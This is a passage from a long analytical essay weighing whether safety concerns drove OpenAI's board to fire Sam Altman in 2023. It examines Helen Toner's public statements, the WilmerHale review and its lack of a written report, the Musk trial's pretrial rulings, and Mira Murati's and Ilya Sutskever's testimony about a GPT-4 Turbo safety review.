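Toner denied little more than that story. Her sentence rules out a dispute over how fast to develop the technology, and probably disputes over releases too, since a director who wants to hold a model back for more testing wants to slow something down. It doesn't rule out a complaint that Altman had given the board false information about safety reviews. That complaint would fit easily within her own explanation, because checking that the reviews take place is part of supervising an AI company.

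Toner wrote "we," so she was describing the other directors' motives as well as her own. She knew theirs only from what they said and did during several weeks of discussion. That gave her far better knowledge than Lightcap or Shear had, but if another director privately hoped to slow the company down, she could have been honest and still wrong about that person's motives.

Toner's post ruled out one explanation for the firing but gave no example of what Altman had done. Many readers thought she had told them nothing, and a reply making that complaint drew about eight times as many likes as the post itself. The directors had given the same explanation as Toner before Altman was reinstated, when they told staff on 19 November that his behavior undermined their ability to supervise the company.

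### Trust, in the Wall Street Journal

Eight days later Toner seemed to go further in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, which Kanebridge News reprinted as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. According to the article, she maintained that safety "wasn't the reason the board wanted to fire Altman" and that a lack of trust was.

This is the broadest denial in any of her public statements from 2023 and 2024, because taken literally it excludes every connection with safety. But the sentence is the reporter's, and none of the remarks the article quotes from Toner contains the word "safety." She may have said that the firing wasn't about safety, that there had been no disagreement about safety, or only that the firing was about trust. The reporter could have condensed any of these into the words the Journal printed. The same day, Robison (2023), in *One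 of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, repeated in Fortune that the firing "wasn't about AI safety." Readers of both articles might have counted two sources, but Robison was summarizing the Journal.

The Journal also reported Toner as saying that, because the reason was a lack of trust, dismissing Altman was consistent with the board's duty to ensure that AI systems are built responsibly. This complicates the denial because it connects trust with what the company was building. It comes close to expressing a fear of powerful AI under a chief executive whom nobody can check, although "consistent with" a duty is weaker than "because of" it. Toner declined to give specific reasons or to answer questions about her dealings with Altman.

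### Safety processes join the list

Toner and McCauley made a joint statement in March 2024, when the new board announced the results of the WilmerHale review. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes them as saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable." That was much harsher than anything in Toner's resignation posts, but it still didn't mention safety.

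Toner did mention safety in a podcast interview released on 28 May 2024, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company, and sometimes lied outright to the board. One of her examples was that he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's "small number of formal safety processes," which she said made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes were working or what might need to change. She described no particular case, but *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* mentions one in which Altman told the board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one.

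Her other examples were the launch of ChatGPT, Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, and his attempt to push her off the board. The last began with what does look like a safety disagreement. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper arguing that ChatGPT's launch had led big technology companies to rush out their own products, and crediting Anthropic with avoiding hype by holding its chatbot back. Altman told her that she had harmed OpenAI by criticizing it so publicly. In the podcast, however, she said that the substance of the paper had nothing to do with the firing. The problem, she said, was that Altman then lied to other directors to get rid of her, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

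McCauley co-wrote a similar account that month. Two days before the podcast came out, The Economist published Toner and McCauley's *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024), which called for government regulation because, in their experience, self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They also wrote that Altman's long-standing patterns of behavior had, "among other things," undermined "the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols," as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024).

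McCauley had not joined Toner in denying a safety motive in 2023, so those denials bind her only through Toner's "we."

News reports overstated the former directors' accusation, as they had overstated the denials of November 2023. When the new board replied in The Economist, Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) described the former directors as alleging that concerns over AI safety had "necessitated" the removal. In the passage The Decoder quotes, they complained that they could not exercise oversight, including over safety protocols.

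### A changed story or a fuller one?

One could easily argue that Toner gave each audience the account that suited her at the time. In December 2023 she said safety wasn't the reason for the firing, but by May 2024 she listed false information about safety among the reasons. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) recounts the departure that month of Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team working on how to control superhuman AI. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and OpenAI disbanded the team. By then, an accusation about safety was sure to get attention. It also suited an article in favor of regulation better than a story about an investment fund would have.

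The exact words don't support this very well. In November she denied wanting to slow OpenAI down, and in May she didn't say that she had wanted to. None of her examples in the podcast concerns the pace of development. The complaint about supervision is the same in both years, but more detailed in the second. In the resignation post, it was that the directors couldn't effectively supervise "the company," and in The Economist, that they couldn't oversee "key decisions and internal safety protocols."

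The Journal's sentence is harder to defend. By Toner's own later account, Altman had misled the board about a safety process, which would have astonished anyone relying on the Journal's report that December. If she spoke as broadly as the reporter wrote, she left people with a false impression.

Both accounts can still be true, because a director who votes to remove a chief executive for misreporting a safety review can honestly say that the reason was a loss of trust.

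Two further facts suggest that Toner was adding to her story rather than changing it. Sutskever's document about Altman already contained a section on the deployment safety board weeks before the removal, so the accusation predated the friendly climate of May 2024. Toner also kept denying the old theory after she made the new accusation. In February 2025 she told Greenberg (2025), in *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board*, that a public story had taken hold within hours in which the firing was about "safety versus progress" and a board that was "freaked out." She called that story "not at all connected to reality." She would hardly have said this nine months later if she had switched to a safety explanation. Toner evidently saw no conflict between saying that Altman misled the board about safety processes and saying that the board wasn't trying to hold back progress.

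One could still suspect that Toner exaggerated the importance of the safety processes in 2024. She gave them as one example among several and said she couldn't share every example, so the podcast doesn't show whether the directors would have acted without that one. She did say that being unable to believe the chief executive was unworkable for any board, and "especially" for one that was supposed to provide independent oversight. This suggests that the subject of the falsehoods mattered to her, but she didn't say that it decided her vote.

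### Why she said so little in 2023

Toner waited six months to say publicly that Altman had misled the directors about safety, and her critics may wonder why. One reason was the review that the incoming board had promised, which she mentioned in her resignation posts. The host of The TED AI Show said that she had followed advice to keep quiet during the review, and Toner described the podcast as her first long interview since the review closed. The review also gave her a reason to be truthful, because she was an obvious witness and investigators could compare her public statements with the board's documents and the other directors' recollections.

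She gave more reasons in 2025 in another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. She said that as a former director she still had duties of confidentiality, which former employees did not have. Lawyers might compare her statements and make trouble out of minor discrepancies, and she might have to testify. Other people had also told her things in confidence. She added that no "big deep dark secret" remained, and that a full account would mostly add boring detail.

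Toner's explanation for her silence is more credible because she also kept quiet when speaking would have helped her. In November 2023 Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a breakthrough called Q* shortly before the removal. Many people concluded that a frightening discovery had panicked the directors. In the 2025 interview Toner called the story "totally false." She said the directors knew about the research but had received no such letter. She hadn't contradicted the rumor because she didn't want to reveal anything about the work before OpenAI did, and by 2025 the company had released the models that came out of it, o1 and o3. Since she left a damaging falsehood uncorrected for more than a year, her silence about safety processes in 2023 is poor evidence that she had no complaint about them.

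### The lawyer's warning and the "mission" remark

During the staff revolt, a lawyer for OpenAI warned Toner that she could be violating her fiduciary duties, a director's legal duties to act in the organization's interests. According to her account in Kanebridge News, he argued that the directors would be breaking the law by staying on, because they would have failed in those duties if the company collapsed. She considered this an "intimidation tactic." The board also faced a legal threat from investors, who were looking for ways to force it to reverse its decision, according to The Irish Times.

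The warning may have influenced how she described the removal. "Supervise the company, which was our role and responsibility" is how a director would put it if she expected to defend herself in court. But fear of a lawsuit doesn't explain why she would deny a safety motive. OpenAI's nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, so a director who had acted to prevent a dangerous release could also have said she was doing her duty.

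When the lawyer told Toner that the company might collapse, she answered, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." This reply did her more harm than anything else she said that week. The public learned of it from the employees' letter of 20 November, which Neowin reproduced. The letter attributed the remark to the whole board and gave no context.

Sutskever described the scene under oath two years later. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, executives told the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that." In the Journal's account, she was answering a lawyer, while Sutskever remembered her answering the executives. Both versions can be right, since the Journal also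 reports that executives were in the room, and in both she was rejecting an argument for bringing Altman back.

Toner told the Journal she had meant that the mission doesn't, by definition, require OpenAI to continue to exist. This is true, and the board's power to halt the company's attempt to build AGI would make little sense otherwise. Sutskever testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission, though he was sure that November 2023 wasn't such a case. But Toner's explanation is milder than her remark, which was about the collapse threatening the company that weekend. The word "actually" also makes it sound as though she meant it.

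The remark is weak evidence of why she voted to remove Altman. She made it after the vote, while arguing with people who were pressing her to reverse it. A director who wanted to stop OpenAI might have said it, but so might one who had dismissed a chief executive for dishonesty and was now hearing that the company would be destroyed unless she took him back. It fits the first director a little better, so it counts slightly in favor of a safety motive. It does show that she put the mission ahead of the company, as the board's rules required.

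Toner also told the Journal that the directors had "worked very hard to ensure the company could continue succeeding," and they eventually let Altman return. Letting him return doesn't prove that she had no wish to slow OpenAI down, because most of the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft otherwise.

### The charge of a takeover

Toner's critics took the remark as confirmation of what they already believed about her. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many have concluded that advanced AI is one of the greatest dangers facing humanity. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote during the crisis that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the world's path to the benefits of AI.

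The charge had some basis in the directors' backgrounds. Toner had been an active member of the effective altruism movement and had worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants based on the movement's principles. She took over her OpenAI board seat from Holden Karnofsky, her former manager at Open Philanthropy, whose wife had co-founded Anthropic. McCauley had links to organizations that promote effective altruism. Toner told the Journal that both she and the movement had changed a lot since 2014, and the Journal reported that she had begun to distance herself from it.

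The critics could later also cite Sutskever's deposition. He testified that on the weekend after the removal the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that he remembered Toner as the most supportive of them. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach, and the talks ended almost immediately. The talks would fit a planned takeover, but they would also fit a board looking for someone to run a company whose staff were in revolt.

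Toner therefore had a strong reason in late 2023 to deny that safety was her motive, whether or not it was. If she had said that she removed Altman because he was moving too fast, she would have admitted what Khosla alleged. She also worked on AI policy in Washington, where a reputation for nearly wrecking a leading American company out of fear of its products would not have helped her.

But she also had reasons to claim a safety motive. People worried about AI risk would have rallied to her, and many of them were her friends and colleagues. The removal would have looked principled, when most of the industry thought it was a blunder. "We thought he was taking dangerous risks" is also much easier to defend in public than a loss of trust that one can't explain. It's hard to say which incentive was stronger, but in the first weeks it was probably the incentive to deny a safety motive, because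 the takeover charge was widespread and Toner was its main target.

In September 2024, a Senate subcommittee invited people with inside knowledge of AI companies to testify. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) called AI smarter than humans "potentially extremely dangerous" and warned that some companies let the launch date determine how much safety work gets done, when the safety work should determine the launch date. If OpenAI's board had fired Altman for rushing, his firing would have been an obvious example, but she didn't mention it. She said only that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line." Confidentiality is unlikely to explain the omission, since four months earlier she had publicly accused Altman of misinforming the board about safety processes.

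Toner's denial counts for more than Lightcap's, which he had reason to issue whether or not it was true. She had made her career in AI policy and safety, and when she joined the board Altman himself praised her "emphasis on safety." If she had voted to remove him for going too fast, she would probably have said so once the review was over and she was publicly accusing him of lying. Instead she kept denying it, though that story would have helped her argue for regulation. Her denial is good evidence that she, at least, did not vote to remove Altman in order to slow OpenAI down. It does not suggest that safety was irrelevant, because she was also the first to tell the public that he had misled the board about safety processes.

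## The WilmerHale review and the new board's use of it

On 8 December 2023, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate why the old board had fired Altman. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chaired the new board, which also included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023), Taylor and Summers interviewed "several leading law firms" before choosing two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. On 8 March 2024, the company announced that the review was complete and that Altman would rejoin the board.

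The announcement ended with a short summary of the findings. According to OpenAI, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and read more than 30,000 documents. They examined the "management and governance issues" that people had raised with the old board, and some others they identified themselves.

WilmerHale found that the removal followed from a breakdown in the relationship and a "loss of trust" between the board and Altman. It "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security," or out of concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. According to the summary, the directors acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. They hoped that firing him would ease "internal management challenges"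 and didn't expect it to destabilize the company. The review concluded that they were entitled to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

### What the list of excluded causes leaves open

The list looks a lot like Lightcap's, which also covered safety, security and finances, but it adds the pace of development. It therefore addresses the theory that many employees and reporters held that November. It rules out a dispute over speed or a fault in a product as the cause, and almost certainly a dispute over whether some model was safe enough to release. Lawyers usually read "arise out of" broadly, so denying that a decision arose out of something is a broad denial.

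Still, the summary rules out concerns about "product safety," which is narrower than safety. It also rules out concerns about OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and partners, but not about Altman's statements to the board, probably because the directors' complaint was about those statements. These wording choices deserve a closer reading than Shear's late-night post, because lawyers had three months to prepare the findings and somebody presumably checked each phrase before OpenAI published the summary.

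If a director complained that Altman had misreported a safety review, a lawyer sorting the directors' reasons could have classified the complaint under either product safety or trust. Toner later described a similar complaint. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, she testified that her concerns grew when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review by the deployment safety board, and that Altman told the directors the model didn't need one.

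The summary doesn't mention the deployment safety board, though Sutskever's document had accused Altman of lying about it and the lawyers were supposed to examine issues that people had raised with the old board. The published text doesn't show whether the lawyers looked into the accusation and found nothing in it, found that it was true but made no difference to the vote, or counted it as part of the loss of trust.

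The summary also doesn't rule out that the directors feared powerful AI under a chief executive whom nobody could check. Losing trust in him would be part of that fear, and the summary doesn't discuss why trust mattered so much to these directors.

### The finding about candor

WilmerHale also concluded that the board's post of 17 November, which said Altman had not been consistently candid with the directors, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales." This finding got less attention than the list of causes the review ruled out, but it matters just as much. If the directors had fired Altman for moving too fast and cited his lack of candor as a cover, the post would not have been accurate. So the review supports the directors' explanation as well as the denials.

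That isn't quite a finding that Altman misled anyone, because a post can accurately report what four people believed even if they were wrong. But nothing in the summary indicates that they were wrong about his candor, even though it comes from a board that was announcing its full confidence in him. If the lawyers had concluded that he was candid all along, OpenAI would surely have published that first.

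The phrase "did not mandate removal" does not imply that the lawyers found no lies. That would follow only if lying to a board required dismissal, and very little obliges a board to dismiss its chief executive. The summary says the directors had "broad discretion," which would have let them fire Altman if he had misled them or give him another chance.

News reports made the finding sound more favorable to Altman than it was. Fortune (2024) interpreted the review as finding that the board should not have fired him. The Japan Times more carefully reported that the review had cleared him of any wrongdoing that would have mandated his firing, though many readers probably remembered only that it cleared him.

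### A review without a written report

The public knows these findings only from OpenAI's summary, which was released by the same committee that commissioned the review. Each "WilmerHale found" in the summary is OpenAI's description of what its lawyers concluded.

For two years it was unclear whether a longer document existed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of OpenAI, assumed one did, and pointed out in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the company had put the finding about trust on its website but not the full report.

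In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", which they also discussed on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). In an interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that WilmerHale's findings had been "kept out of writing." He and Marantz had confirmed that the firm gave them only in oral briefings. Farrow said that the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, by contrast, ran to hundreds of published pages, and that many legal experts he spoke to found the lack of a report extraordinary.

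OpenAI's summary fits his account. It says WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times but never mentions a report. Altman also seems to have assumed there were oral briefings. Farrow asked whether anyone besides the two directors overseeing the review had received one, and Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow thought it was untrue but acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed.

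So there is probably no written report. The lawyers must have kept notes of dozens of interviews, but notes don't record what the firm concluded. Without a report, nobody outside the briefings can check the summary against the findings, and a director who joined later has to rely on the memories of the few people who were there. Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* that one of those people, Summers, left the board in November 2025.

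Keeping the findings oral also left less for an opponent to demand in court. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the firing, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). A written report would have been an obvious request for his lawyers, although OpenAI would have fought to withhold it.

Shivon Zilis complained at the trial about the secrecy. Zilis sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023 and has four children with Musk, whose lawyers called her as a witness. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) paraphrases her as saying that the firm OpenAI hired had not told the public what really happened. She found this "more concerning than anything else" about the aftermath of the firing, including the departure of the directors who had voted for it.

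Her complaint is partly fair, but she was in no position to say what the public had missed. She was no longer a director when the board fired Altman, and she texted him afterwards that she had "no idea what's going on." She was also wrong to blame the law firm. If the public should have learned more, it was up to OpenAI to tell it, because a law firm can't publish a client's confidential business on its own initiative.

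### What OpenAI and its lawyers stood to gain

While the review was under way, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) asked outside lawyers about the purpose of such inquiries. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said this one felt "more like a showpiece," meant to restore the confidence of investors and employees. Jason de Bretteville, who advises boards, said companies like to use law firms because attorney-client privilege protects whatever the investigators find. This privilege lets a client keep its communications with its lawyers secret, even from a court. He added that publishing the findings generally isn't in a company's interest. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, thought secrecy might backfire because regulators were looking at OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and would suspect the company had something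 to hide.

A company can get around this difficulty by publishing a short summary of privileged work. OpenAI could announce the conclusions that helped it and withhold the rest. The list of excluded causes was helpful because customers could read that the firing had nothing to do with an unsafe product, and investors could read that it had nothing to do with what OpenAI had told them about their money.

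Taylor and Summers had their own reasons to want the matter closed. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman had "secured a more favorable board" when he returned, and Farrow describes them as directors whom Altman helped install. Taylor and Summers have pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. Both can be true because they joined as part of a negotiated settlement. By March 2024 they had been working with Altman for more than three months, and if they had announced that he lied to his directors, they would have had to explain why he still had the job.

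The witnesses may have been cautious as well. *An OA update*, a forum post written as the review was ending, passes on a claim that the investigators offered no confidentiality and looked narrowly at the firing. The claim is second-hand, and the part about scope seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that the lawyers took up additional issues. But if the investigators offered no confidentiality, employees had no assurance that Altman, who was running the company again, wouldn't find out about any criticism they made of him.

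But the investigators did interview former directors, and Taylor and Summers later said that both Toner and McCauley had given the review ample input. Either woman could have exposed a false account of why she voted to fire Altman. When OpenAI published the summary, Toner and McCauley released a statement condemning deception and resistance to oversight, but they did not dispute the causes the summary ruled out. D'Angelo, who knew his own reasons for firing Altman, was on the board that accepted the findings.

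WilmerHale also had a reputation to protect. Days before OpenAI hired it, the firm had coached the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania for a congressional hearing on antisemitism that went so badly that one of them soon resigned. After that, the firm would have wanted to avoid being caught in a falsehood by OpenAI's former directors much more than it might have wanted to please a famous new client.

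The exclusions are therefore probably true as worded. The one about pace adds to Toner's denial, because she could only infer the other directors' motives, while the lawyers could compare several people's accounts with the documents. But these safeguards make false statements less likely and do little to prevent omissions. If lies about safety reviews had contributed to the firing, the committee could have published the same sentences, and the former directors would have struggled to identify a false one.

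### The reply in The Economist

Taylor and Summers cited the finding in May 2024, when they replied in The Economist to Toner and McCauley's article there on regulating AI companies. According to Reuters, the board agreed with the former directors that AI needs effective regulation. It did not accept their account of events at OpenAI. Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement," and quoted the list of excluded causes in support.

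Taylor and Summers made a broader claim than the sentence they quoted supports. According to OpenAI's own summary, WilmerHale ruled out concerns about product safety and security and about the pace of development as reasons for the firing. Taylor and Summers broadened these to "any kind of AI safety concern." They may have heard something broader in the oral briefings, but they didn't say so, and nobody can check.

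They also changed the summary's wording, from saying that the decision did not "arise out of" the listed concerns to saying that no safety concern "necessitated" it. A concern can contribute to a decision without making it necessary. They thus deny a claim that is easy to refute and that Toner and McCauley don't seem to have made. Toner and McCauley complained that Altman had undermined the board's oversight.

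Marcus accused Taylor and Summers of attacking a straw man. He argued that the old board had always said it acted over candor and that the review supported this, yet their reply left out the finding about lost trust. He is right about the omission, which is serious because that finding was right beside the sentence they quoted. But he goes too far when he says they didn't address trust at all. They wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues," which is a statement about candor.

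Toner and McCauley were describing how Altman had treated their board before November 2023. Taylor and Summers's account doesn't cover that period. It describes how he treated a new board afterwards, when he had just lost his job over this complaint and lawyers were going through his messages. He could have been evasive with the first board and open with the second.

They also responded to Toner's complaint that the old board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That might explain why nobody at the company thought the launch worth mentioning to the directors, but it doesn't contradict Toner's statement that the board didn't know. Marcus also noted that the earlier model was a tool for programmers, not a chatbot for the public.

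Toner and McCauley had brought up safety protocols in an article about whether AI companies can govern themselves, and a casual reader might well have wrongly concluded that they fired Altman to avert some danger. Taylor and Summers corrected that mistake in their reply, but they didn't say whether Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, as Toner had publicly accused him of doing that same week. They had sat through WilmerHale's briefings, so they were unusually well placed to say. They wrote only that the review had thoroughly examined the issues she was raising and that they regretted her returning to them.

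### What the jury was allowed to hear

In 2026 Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep the review out of his trial against OpenAI. He argued that it would unfairly prejudice the jury, that it contained hearsay, and that OpenAI was claiming privilege selectively. Companies often face this last objection when they publicize their lawyers' conclusions but withhold the work behind them.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it says. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The problem would have been serious with OpenAI's summary, which is a company's account of what lawyers concluded from what witnesses told them. The press release alone would have given Musk's lawyers nobody to question about any of those steps.

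Gonzalez Rogers granted Musk's motion in part in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated 25 March. She allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, because it is "neither surprising nor controversial" that an organization relies on legal advice. They could not tell jurors what the advice was. Defense witnesses also could not say that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. OpenAI could not strengthen its case by describing how thorough the review had been, because that would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself."

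She saw no basis for admitting any of the five exhibits attached to the motion: a set of board resolutions, the press release with the results, two exhibits of emails about the media coverage, and a social media post by Murati. None of these was a written report, which fits Farrow's account but proves little, since OpenAI could have withheld a privileged one.

Atkins (2026), in *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial*, described the judge as excluding evidence on the investigation, which is right in substance but omits the small part of the motion that she denied. She said she was worried that the jurors could not judge how much weight the findings deserved unless the two sides first fought over how the lawyers had reached them. She did not say that the findings were wrong or that WilmerHale had done poor work, and she did not expressly rest the ruling on hearsay.

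Elsewhere in the order she did apply the hearsay rule, to two articles that Musk's lawyers wanted to use. They could not introduce a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal by having McCauley respond to passages from it, because no witness at the trial had written it. They could play the jury Toner and McCauley's testimony about the Economist article, because the two had written it and had answered questions about it under oath. OpenAI still could not show the jury the finding that Taylor and Summers had used to answer Toner and McCauley.

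## The testimony of Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever

The jurors could not hear WilmerHale's conclusions, but they heard testimony from the two executives whose complaints had helped bring about Altman's removal. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied most of the screenshots in the 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, sent to the three independent directors. If anyone had persuaded the directors that OpenAI's models were dangerous or that the company was moving too fast, it would most likely have been Murati or Sutskever, who understood the technology far better than the directors did.

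Murati came closer to a denial. She testified that her criticism of Altman "is completely management related." In the same deposition she said he had given her false information about a safety review, which at first seems to conflict with that statement.

### The GPT-4 Turbo episode

On 6 May 2026, the jury watched a video of Murati's deposition. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

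The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Sutskever's memo has a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB," and Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, called its subject "the Turbo matter" when questioning Sutskever. McCauley agreed in her deposition that a false claim of legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo was one of the incidents behind the directors' decision.

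"Jason" is Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. After speaking to Altman, Murati checked with Kwon. She testified that she found a "misalignment" between the two men and confirmed that what they were saying was "not the same thing." To be safe, she then made sure the model went through the safety board.

Only Murati's account of her conversation with Kwon is public, and she did not quote him. He may have told her that the model needed a review, or only that he had never said it didn't. Eddy asked Sutskever whether Kwon had in fact been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, which suggests that Sutskever's memo had said so. Sutskever replied that he had got the information from Murati and believed it.

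Peters wrote that Altman "lied" to Murati. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, wrote at one point that Altman had "incorrectly" told Murati about the clearance, which is closer to Murati's answer that his statement was not true as she understood it. A lie also requires that he knew it was untrue, and she gave less evidence of that. Altman could have misunderstood Kwon or relied on another lawyer, or Kwon could have told the two of them different things. But Murati plainly didn't think it was an honest mix-up. She worked with both men, thought the discrepancy serious enough to document, and said that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others.

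Murati and Toner disagree about whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Murati says she made sure it did, while Toner testified that OpenAI released the model without a review. Sutskever, whose memo made the accusation, told Eddy he didn't know whether it had.

Murati is probably the better witness on this point because safety was among the departments she ran, and she says she arranged the review herself. Toner was an outside director who depended on what executives told her. There was also time for a review, since the memo was already weeks old when the directors acted, and Murati's exchange with Altman therefore probably took place before the November release. Both women could be right if the safety board reviewed the model only after customers had it. Even if the model was reviewed, that doesn't show what the reviewers thought of it.

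The accounts of this episode from Murati, Sutskever and McCauley all go back to Murati, so it is less well supported than it looks. Murati heard Altman's claim. Sutskever heard about it from her, and every screenshot in that section of his memo came from her. McCauley said that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect." The best support for Murati's account is that she recorded the matter in 2023, when she still worked for Altman and nobody had sued.

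### "Completely management related"

A complaint about management can also be about safety. Suppose the director of a hospital tells the head surgeon that the pharmacy has agreed to skip a check on a new drug. The surgeon calls the pharmacy, learns that it hasn't agreed to this, and has the check done. She might then complain that she can't run her department under someone who tells her things like that. She could reasonably call this a complaint about management, though a patient who heard the story would say it was about safety.

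Murati objected to being misled by her boss, and what he misled her about happened to be a safety process. She described no disagreement with him over how much risk to accept, and by her account the model got its review. Her two positions are therefore consistent if "management related" describes the kind of wrong she was complaining about rather than its subject.

If a witness says her concerns are "completely" about management, most people will conclude that none of them involved safety, which Murati's own testimony contradicts. But she may have meant something narrower. Field reports the remark together with Murati's statement that she stood by her earlier criticisms of Altman, many of which she had put in a document dated 30 September 2022 and apparently shared with him. If the lawyer had just asked her about those criticisms, she may not have meant "completely" to cover GPT-4 Turbo.

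Murati's 2022 notes read like a manager's complaints. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was producing "chaos and churn," and that the company talked about focus but in practice tried to "do-everything and do it fast." She objected to learning of Altman's concerns from other people, and asked him to come to her directly when he was unsure how things were going. She also wrote that his attitude to the company's top goal, $100 million in revenue, was that "it didn't matter how we got to this number."

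In the passages of these notes that became public, Murati complained that the pressure to do everything fast and reach a revenue target kept changing priorities and moving staff around. Such pressure may well lead a company to cut corners on testing, so a reader could see the beginnings of a safety disagreement here, but she didn't write that anything OpenAI was building might hurt anyone. In her deposition, she similarly said that she had "an incredibly hard job" and was asking Altman to lead with clarity and not undermine her. According to Bensinger and Babu, who covered the testimony for Reuters, her concern was about his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another."

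That last complaint fits the GPT-4 Turbo episode well. Altman told Murati one thing and Kwon told her another, and she had to find out who was right before she could do her job.

Even read broadly, Murati's testimony describes her own concerns. She had no vote on the removal, and four directors who read her screenshots could have seen something in them that she did not. A false statement about a safety review might irritate an executive who could correct it with one conversation, but it would be more alarming to part-time directors who had no such check and whose legal duty was to the mission. Her testimony is therefore good evidence that she didn't go to the board with a dispute about risk or speed, but much weaker evidence of how the directors interpreted the material she gave them.

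### "Hand on agi"

One of Murati's own messages suggests otherwise. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts between early Sunday evening, 19 November 2023, and Monday morning, and these later became trial exhibits. Murati was in touch with the directors, but Altman was not, and they had refused to let him join a meeting. He asked her to indicate whether things were going well or badly, and she answered, "Directionally very bad."

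Altman also asked whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi."

If the directors said this, at least one of them was worried about who would control very powerful AI. That is a safety concern in an ordinary sense of the word, though it has nothing to do with release dates. One reason to take Murati's report seriously is that she wrote it privately, soon after talking to the directors, to someone who needed accurate information from her. She also had no evident motive to invent a remark about AGI.

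But Murati was by then working to reverse the directors' decision, and people in a fight tend to make the other side sound more extreme than it is. The first half of her report, that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, was surely an exaggeration, because they went on negotiating and let Altman return within three days. She may therefore have exaggerated the rest too.

The directors were also explaining, while bargaining, why they wouldn't give way. People under that sort of pressure often give the grandest justification they have, whatever their original reason for acting. The phrase "hand on agi" may also mean little more than "in charge" at OpenAI. The company exists to build AGI, so anybody who didn't want Altman to run it could have put it that way.

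The text makes it somewhat more likely that the directors talked about AGI when they explained themselves that weekend. It can't show which of them did, what words they used, or whether they had thought the same way when they signed the decision on Thursday.

### Murati's part in the removal and the return

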